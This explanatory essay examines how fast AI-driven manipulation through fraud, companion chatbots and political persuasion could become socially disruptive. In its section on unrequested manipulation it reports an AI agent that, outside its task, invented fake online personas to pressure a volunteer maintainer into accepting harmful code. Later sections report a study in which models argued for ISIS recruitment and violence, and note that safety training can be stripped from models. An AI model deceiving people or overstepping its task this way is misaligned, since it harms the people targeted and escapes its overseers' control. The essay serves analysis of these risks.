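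In this experiment, the AI earned more trust than the humans did, even though it wrote messages of about 10 to 30 words and waited minutes before replying. Volunteers described it as attentive, positive and a good listener. In political debates, by contrast, AI lost its lead over coached experts when researchers limited it to human speed and length. Patience may therefore help an AI in a relationship as much as having many facts helps it in an argument. It would still have to beat experienced scammers before anyone could call it better than the experts.

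### Companions and repeated contact

Experiments with a single conversation cannot show whether an AI's influence grows over time. Gressel and colleagues had volunteers talk to their partners for a week, but measured trust in each partner only at the end. The volunteers might have come to trust the AI gradually or made up their minds on the first evening. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to talk to the same AI for a day, a week or a month, and then having it make the same request of everyone.

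Researchers can study longer relationships with companion chatbots, which people knowingly use as friends or partners. In a trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published in 2025, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it more tended to end up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also measured how people felt, not whether the chatbot could change their beliefs or get them to do something.

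OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people. Most of them were probably not being harmed, and some may have been glad of the company, but an update that made ChatGPT manipulative could hurt them most.

In the best-known court case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the chatbots. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. If Garcia was right, the harm came about a year and a half after the service opened to the public, and no one at the company had to intend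 it.

AI companions can harm people in a different way from fraud. Their makers profit mainly when users keep coming back, and a user who gives up other friends to spend time with a companion may never feel deceived, whereas a fraud victim eventually finds out. This harm can begin almost as soon as a product is popular, but it is much harder to measure than money lost to fraud.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

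Fraudsters and companies have to decide to use AI to manipulate people. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, may start manipulating people without anyone deciding that it should, because manipulation seems to help with the task.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge when one agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to (*Incident Report*, 2026). The agent invented several people online and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

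AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible in some runs. The agents acted outside their task in 10 of 122 runs. AISI can't yet say how likely this would be in other settings, or whether the agent always understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident is good evidence that an agent can manipulate people unprompted, but it isn't a reliable guide to how often this happens.

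This case matters for the interval because no criminal first had to adopt the agent for manipulation. An ordinary user with a difficult task would have been enough. The agent also needed to persuade only one person to affect everyone who used the software. It resembled, in this respect, the imagined AI that wins over an executive, but its target was an ordinary volunteer and its tactics were too crude to work.

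### When individual losses become disruption

Fraud could grow for years without disrupting a country, because many small harms don't necessarily add up to a large one. Shoplifting, for example, happens every day without causing that kind of disruption.

One scale for judging when fraud becomes disruptive is national income. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year.

| Losses in the United States | Amount | Share of national income |
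|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the FBI that mention AI, 2025 | $0.9 billion | 0.003% |
| All complaints to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | 0.07% |
| A wider estimate of online fraud | $150 billion | 0.5% |

The wider estimate comes from the headline of TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026), which adds that most crimes go unreported. If the figure is annual and roughly right, fraud already costs Americans about as much as a mild economic slowdown would. But this would count as AI disruption only if AI were responsible for a large part of the fraud.

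An average over the whole economy also doesn't show how unevenly the losses are spread. In 2025, more than 12,000 Americans over 60 each reported losing over $100,000, often with little time left to earn it back. They had already suffered the full harm, regardless of what share of national income the losses made up.

AI's share of all fraud losses is a more sensitive measure. Complaints that mention AI accounted for 4.3% of reported losses in 2025. Even if AI was involved in ten times that amount, or 43%, it did not necessarily cause those losses. A scammer who used ChatGPT to translate a message might have stolen the same money using another translation program. It would be more useful to know how much of the loss would not have happened without AI, but nobody has measured this.

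A reasonable threshold would be the point at which those extra losses reach about $21 billion a year, the record total Americans reported losing in 2025, because AI alone would then have doubled that total. As an illustration, if AI caused all of the $893 million in 2025 and the amount doubled every year, it would pass $21 billion in 2030 and $150 billion in 2033. If AI caused only a tenth of the $893 million, both dates would come three or four years later.

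The influence of AI companions is better measured by the share of adults who would follow a chatbot's advice on a serious matter, such as leaving a spouse or stopping a medicine, against the advice of family and friends, than by money. If surveys and experiments put that share at one in a thousand, the problem would be one for doctors and the courts. At one in ten, whoever controlled the chatbots would have more influence over private life than any company or government has had before.

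## Whether the usual brakes on new technology apply

New technologies have usually taken decades to change how a society works, and some people expect AI manipulation to be just as slow. Others expect disruption sooner because they think the obstacles that slowed earlier inventions, such as old equipment and cautious regulators, hardly affect someone who wants to manipulate people. The history of those inventions shows what the obstacles were, and so which ones a fraudster, a campaign or a government would face.

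### Electricity, mobile phones and chatbots

Economists usually cite electricity as an example of a technology that spread slowly. The economic historian Paul David (1990) reports that only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, 17 years after commercial power stations opened. Electric lighting reached half of homes in the 1920s, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on the parallel with AI. Factories adopted electricity almost as slowly. It supplied just over half of the power used in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to David and Wright (1999) in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

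Factory owners delayed electrifying mainly because it didn't pay to replace a factory that still worked. In the old factories, a steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines through heavy shafts and belts, and many owners used electric motors only to turn sections of those shafts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, once utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could build regional networks. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital, which had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

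A fraud gang can give its typists a chatbot in an afternoon because it has no factory to replace. But a political campaign that only adds AI to its usual mass texts may gain little, like factory owners who attached an electric motor to their old drive shafts. If AI persuades well only when campaigns are organised around long conversations with voters, they may need several elections to learn how to work that way.

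Electricity spread more slowly than most later inventions. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that 166 countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended this work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and green energy, and found an average of 41 years.

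| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These lags measure how long a technology took to arrive in a country, not how long most people there took to start using it. They are estimates, and Fink and colleagues kept only the 57% that were plausible and precise. Newer technologies generally spread faster, but electric vehicles took more than twice as long as personal computers, although both date from the same year in this list.

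It is tempting to extend the trend to chatbots. Fink and colleagues fitted this line to the lags for all countries and technologies:

ln(lag in years) = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

For a technology invented in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, the formula gives a delay of about 8 years. Fink and colleagues also fitted a separate line to technologies invented after 1990, which gives about a year and a half, so the same history can support either figure. Neither is their forecast. The second line depends on just three generations of mobile network, each of which could reuse some of the masts and customers of the one before.

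Individuals took up chatbots unusually fast. By August 2024, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024), whereas 20% of people were using the internet after two years and 20% a personal computer after three. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts generative AI use at 45% by late 2024. The paper counts from each technology's first mass-market product, which came long after its invention, so it leaves out the internet's years as a tool for researchers and the years of language models before ChatGPT.

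By May 2026 the American figure had reached 62%, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Only about a quarter of users, or roughly 15% of adults, used the tools every day. Companies are more hesitant, and executives in most of the seven countries surveyed expected their firms to use generative AI less over the next three years.

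Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating sign-ups as diffusion. Their warning applies less to manipulation, because people who use a chatbot are already exposed to any manipulation it attempts.

### What became of the Cambridge Analytica alarm

People have feared a new persuasion technology before. Critics accused Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, of taking the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent and using it in campaigns, including Donald Trump's in 2016 and the Brexit referendum. Many people came to believe the firm could work out voters' personalities and exploit their weaknesses.

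The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, began investigating the political use of personal data in 2017 and reported to a parliamentary committee in a letter, ICO (2020). It found that Cambridge Analytica was not involved in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries connected with the UK Independence Party, according to the BBC's *Cambridge Analytica 'not involved' in Brexit referendum, says watchdog*. ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims* reports that the firm mostly used common methods of data analysis, and that internal messages showed some of its staff doubted these methods worked.

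Byline Times (2020) objected that newspapers had read too much into the letter, which was a limited reply to the committee's questions, and that informed critics had never claimed the firm worked for the Leave campaigns. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that Cambridge Analytica had an unusually powerful technique, and the staff's doubts are better evidence on that point than the firm's advertising.

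Experimenters can measure how many votes an advertisement changed, which a regulator can't do. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The experiment included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation, political knowledge or how people felt about the candidates. Most presidential advertisements were aimed at the party's own supporters, and fundraising advertisements were the most common kind.

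According to the Cato Institute's summary of the research, an extra $1,000 of spending on online advertisements gained a party at most 30 net votes, or about $33 per vote at best. Earlier research had found that television gained six votes per $1,000, or about $167 each. So the online advertisements may have been useless, or they may have been several times better value than television.

Cambridge Analytica is a good reason to distrust a persuasion company's claims about its own powers. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the firm's method was supposed to work by matching short messages to personality types, whereas AI beat human experts through long, factual conversations. The case also shows that reputation can act as a brake. The scandal destroyed the company, the regulator fined Facebook £500,000, and the Insolvency Service banned the firm's head, Alexander Nix, from running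 a company for seven years.

### The diffusion crux

The general version of this dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term "diffusion crux" for the question of how quickly AGI would transform the economy and society once it existed.

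Those who expect rapid diffusion point to ChatGPT's early growth, but they rely more on what a highly capable system could do. It could learn how a particular office works, fix whatever was stopping people from using it, and improve on the job. They also expect companies and countries to adopt it quickly for fear of falling behind their rivals, and partial automation to speed up further automation. They think past delays are a poor guide because earlier technologies couldn't help with their own adoption. Electricity, for example, couldn't rewire a factory by itself.

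Those who expect slow diffusion reply that regulators, courts and managers will take time to act however capable the system is. They add that robots and power stations take years to build, and that workers and voters may resist. They think diffusion should be measured by how deeply a technology has become part of the economy, not by how many people have opened an account.

Sarma and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Business consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities but substantially worse work on tasks beyond them. In a trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Researchers found that AI had minimal effects on Denmark's labour market up to early 2024. All these results concern models from 2025 or earlier, and today's are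 much more capable.

Both sides can also explain the missing productivity gains. Firms may first need years to retrain staff and reorganise, so a technology that eventually transforms the economy can look disappointing at first, as electricity did. Sarma and colleagues therefore doubt that more adoption figures will settle the question. Settling it may require seeing how a far more capable system performs against the obstacles.

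Many of these obstacles don't apply to a propagandist, but a campaign could easily misjudge its chatbot, as the programmers misjudged their own speed. If it can't tell whether the chatbot is changing minds, it may keep one that fails or abandon one that works, and either mistake would delay effective use of the technology.

### What developers block

A model's developer is the first who could stop it from manipulating people. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether leading models would refuse to try. The researchers told each model to persuade a user, played by a second model, of claims from a set of 600, and a third model judged whether it had made an attempt. The claims ranged from "Cake is better than pie" to conspiracy theories and calls to kidnap people for ransom.

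Every model argued for the harmless claims, and many also argued for the harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to recruit the user to ISIS, and GPT-4o-mini urged the user to attack strangers with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade the user in about 30% of the most ethically fraught cases. GPT-4o refused on 10% to 40% of the plainly harmful topics, depending on the type. After Kowal and colleagues retrained it on harmful examples, it almost never refused.

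The test measures only whether models are willing to argue for a topic, and nobody knows how many real people the arguments would have convinced. The models tested are also more than a year old. Google began work on a fix when it heard about the results, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for the extreme topics. A developer can therefore strengthen this brake quickly, at least against requests that are obviously wrong.

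Most manipulation doesn't involve such requests. A model can refuse to recruit for ISIS, but a romance scammer asks it for a kind message to a widow who has had a bad day. Each reply is innocent on its own, even though it is part of a criminal plan. Political persuasion is even harder to block, because arguing for a tax policy is legal and many people think a chatbot should be able to do it.

In 2025 the two companies with the most detailed policies on AI manipulation changed them in opposite directions. In April, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities it tests for before releasing a model. It had earlier used the framework to rate GPT-4o's writing as a medium risk. OpenAI said it would rely instead on rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In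 September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

Google's approach could delay the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI's approach mostly works after release, which makes sense if the harm a skill does depends on who uses it. But OpenAI can only investigate people who use its own systems.

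### Models that anyone can retrain

Manipulators who lose access to a company's chatbot can switch to an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. AI had beaten expert persuaders in conversations that began in autumn 2025. If the lag in persuasive ability was similar, an open-weight model could have matched that performance by early 2026, well before the midterms.

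Persuasion may not follow the pattern exactly, but there is little reason to think the delay is much longer, since Hackenburg and colleagues had already retrained a model small enough to run on a laptop to match the older GPT-4o in persuasiveness.

Safeguards in the leading models stop lazy and unskilled users, and a company that monitors its own systems can discover a manipulation campaign and warn others. But safeguards can't delay a competent manipulator by more than a few months, and a developer can't take back an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it.

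Manipulation may be easier to block at a later step. Someone using even a perfectly persuasive open-weight model still needs phone numbers, social media accounts and, for fraud, a way to receive money. Phone companies, platforms and banks control these, and can close an account whichever model its owner is using.

### The speed of the law

The European Union's ban on manipulative AI is probably the clearest law against this harm. Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, counts 610 days from the launch of ChatGPT to the AI Act's entry into force in August 2024. The ban began to apply in February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared but several months before the capability date, when AI first beat the experts in conversation.

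The 610 days understate how long European lawmakers took. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the law took more than three years to pass. A government that started from nothing when chatbots became popular would have needed longer than 610 days.

Kim uses the 610 days in a simulation that compares starting a law earlier with enforcing it faster. A law's coverage rises gradually, and the formula for when it is half complete is:

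midpoint = delay before the law starts + half the time it takes to roll out

Starting a two-year rollout a year earlier brings its midpoint forward by a year, while cutting the rollout to one year brings it forward by only six months. In the simulation, the first change reduces the gap between technology and law by 64% and the second by 30%. But these results follow largely from the assumptions, as Kim partly acknowledges, and an unenforced law would reduce the measured gap just as much.

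Enforcing the ban is the harder problem, because a prosecutor would have to show that a chatbot distorted someone's decision and that this caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. A conversation full of true but one-sided facts would probably be legal.

About 30 American states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, according to NHPR, and not all of them require a disclaimer. These laws cover fake pictures, video and sound, so they usually wouldn't apply to a text conversation in which a bot argues for a candidate. An operator in another country can also ignore them.

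### Warier audiences

No law would be necessary if people stopped listening to AI, and there are signs that the public distrusts it. In a poll reported by NHPR, about 61% of Americans (66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats) were concerned that misleading AI-made recordings had affected the midterms. Ryan Leverenz, a programmer in Dallas, told NHPR that "AI is not for things you care about".

This hostility depends on noticing the AI. Jason Riley, a retired navy pilot in Texas, was relieved that so much of it was easy to recognise, and he dreaded the day when it wouldn't be. Voters who laugh at an advertisement showing a politician in a Trojan horse may learn to expect AI advertisements to look silly, which wouldn't help them recognise an AI that poses as a polite stranger and sends them well-informed texts.

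Labels would solve this only if people discounted a message once they knew where it came from. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy. Telling people that an AI had written the message did not make it significantly less persuasive, although most believed the label. The warning of political bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested did make a chatbot less persuasive. People seem to care more about whose side the persuader is on than about whether it is a machine, so a label naming the sponsor might reduce a message's influence more than one saying "made with AI".

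Knowing more about the subject helps, but not much. In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who were relatively well informed about the issue and 7.0 among those who were relatively poorly informed. The lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, defined by traits such as age, politics and personality. Teaching the public more about politics would probably be a weak defence against AI persuasion.

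Audiences may still adapt over a longer period than any experiment has covered, as they did with spam. But spam is easy to recognise, and someone who doesn't know that an AI changed their mind has no reason to be more careful next time.

### Honest and dishonest users

Most new technologies spread fastest among respectable organisations, which have the money to buy them and the staff to use them. AI manipulation may instead spread fastest among less respectable users, because the usual brakes mainly slow people who obey rules and have a reputation to protect.

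| Brake | A campaign that follows the rules | A fraudster or covert operator |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safeguards | Risks losing its account | Retrains an open-weight model |
| Law | Hires lawyers and adds labels | Is often breaking the law already |
| Reputation | Fears a scandal | Uses a false name |
| Distrust of AI | Loses some voters if it admits using AI | Conceals the AI |
| Access to an audience | Has supporters and a familiar name | Has to steal, buy or slowly earn trust |

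The last row is why dishonest users haven't already caused a disaster. A fluent message from an unknown account is easy to ignore. Scammers get around this by spending weeks on one victim, but that would be far too slow for winning votes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a covert operator starts immediately but talks to only 0.5% of an electorate, while a lawful campaign waits four years and then reaches 10%. If both move the people they talk to by the 12.9 points measured in the contest with experts, the operator shifts the average across the electorate by 0.06 points and the campaign shifts it by 1.3. The operator's early start therefore has little effect on the election, and by the time the campaign could affect it, the other party probably has the same tool.

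The early start is enough for fraud to do damage. About 1.3 million people make up 0.5% of US adults. If one in a thousand of them lost $40,000, about the average for a reported romance fraud, the total would be $52 million. The difference between honest and dishonest users therefore shortens the time to disruption much more for fraud than for elections.

Some brakes could also make matters worse. If lawful campaigns label all their AI messages and covert operators label none, voters may assume that unlabeled messages came from people. Strict rules could leave conversational AI mostly to people who ignore the rules. The public would then get little harmless experience with it, and honest campaigns would get little practice responding to it.

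Real users don't always fit into two groups. Cambridge Analytica was a registered company with well-known clients, which gave it access that a criminal wouldn't have but also meant a scandal could destroy it. Hackenburg and colleagues write that campaigns and covert operations are both reportedly using AI for two-way text conversations already. A campaign could also hire a firm without asking how the firm works.

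Users who have a trusted channel and little to fear from the law are more dangerous than users with only one of these advantages. A government that controls its country's courts and main chatbot has both. It can write the rules, does not have to label AI content, and provides services its citizens depend on. The owner of a popular chatbot in a democracy has a similar audience, but its customers, its employees or the courts might object. For users like these, most of the usual brakes depend on somebody inside the organisation refusing to take part or talking to a journalist.

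### Forecasts with dates

Many people have published dates for advanced AI, but the dates refer to different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 (median) | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers (median) | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus, a prediction platform, as of 2025 | AI meets a list of tests for general intelligence, some involving robots | About 2030 |
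| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in January 2026 | AI performs at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields | 2027 or 2028 |
| Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist | AI advertisements are as good as any ever made | 2028 |

Sarma and colleagues report all of these except the last, which comes from NHPR. Steinhauser's is the only one about influencing people. He expects that voters won't be able to tell that AI made the advertisements, but he doesn't say when such advertisements would decide an election. He works in campaigning, so he may know more about advertisements than about AI.

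The 69-year gap between the survey's two dates mostly shows how strongly the wording of a question affects the answer. Even with the same definition, a change of wording can move the estimates by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues say the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability, which suggests that the gap measures how long society would take to use what AI can do. But for that date, the survey asked when machines could feasibly do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and told respondents to disregard adoption.

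All the forecast dates for general AI have also been moving closer. The survey's median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, and Metaculus's estimates once put general AI about 50 years away. Forecasts made by several methods have moved in the same direction, which is some evidence that the change is real. But hardly any of these forecasts have come due, so nobody knows which forecasters are good at predicting general AI.

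Much of the debate among scenario writers is about "takeoff", the period after AI reaches human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls it slow if it takes decades or longer and fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead. In his slow takeoff, the economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. AI could corrupt a country's politics without a takeoff by either definition, since the models might not improve and the economy might grow normally.

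None of these forecasts gives the time between AI learning to manipulate people and a large social disruption. Three come closest. Interpol expects AI to help fraud escalate over three to five years, but doesn't say what level of AI ability that period starts from. Barnes guesses that persuasive AI would need several years to spread, but doesn't say how widely it would have spread by then. *My AI Opinions* estimates the delay between AI being able to do most office jobs and actually doing them, which concerns work rather than manipulation.

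To fill the gap, a forecaster would have to define when the interval starts and when it ends. For fraud, the question could be whether AI will cause more than $21 billion in additional losses in the United States before 2031, as estimated by a named body. For elections, it could be whether a court or an official inquiry in a democracy will find before 2031 that AI conversations changed who won. An inquiry might never be able to prove an effect of half a percentage point, so even a well-informed forecaster could give a low probability to such a finding and a higher one to AI conversations actually changing who won.
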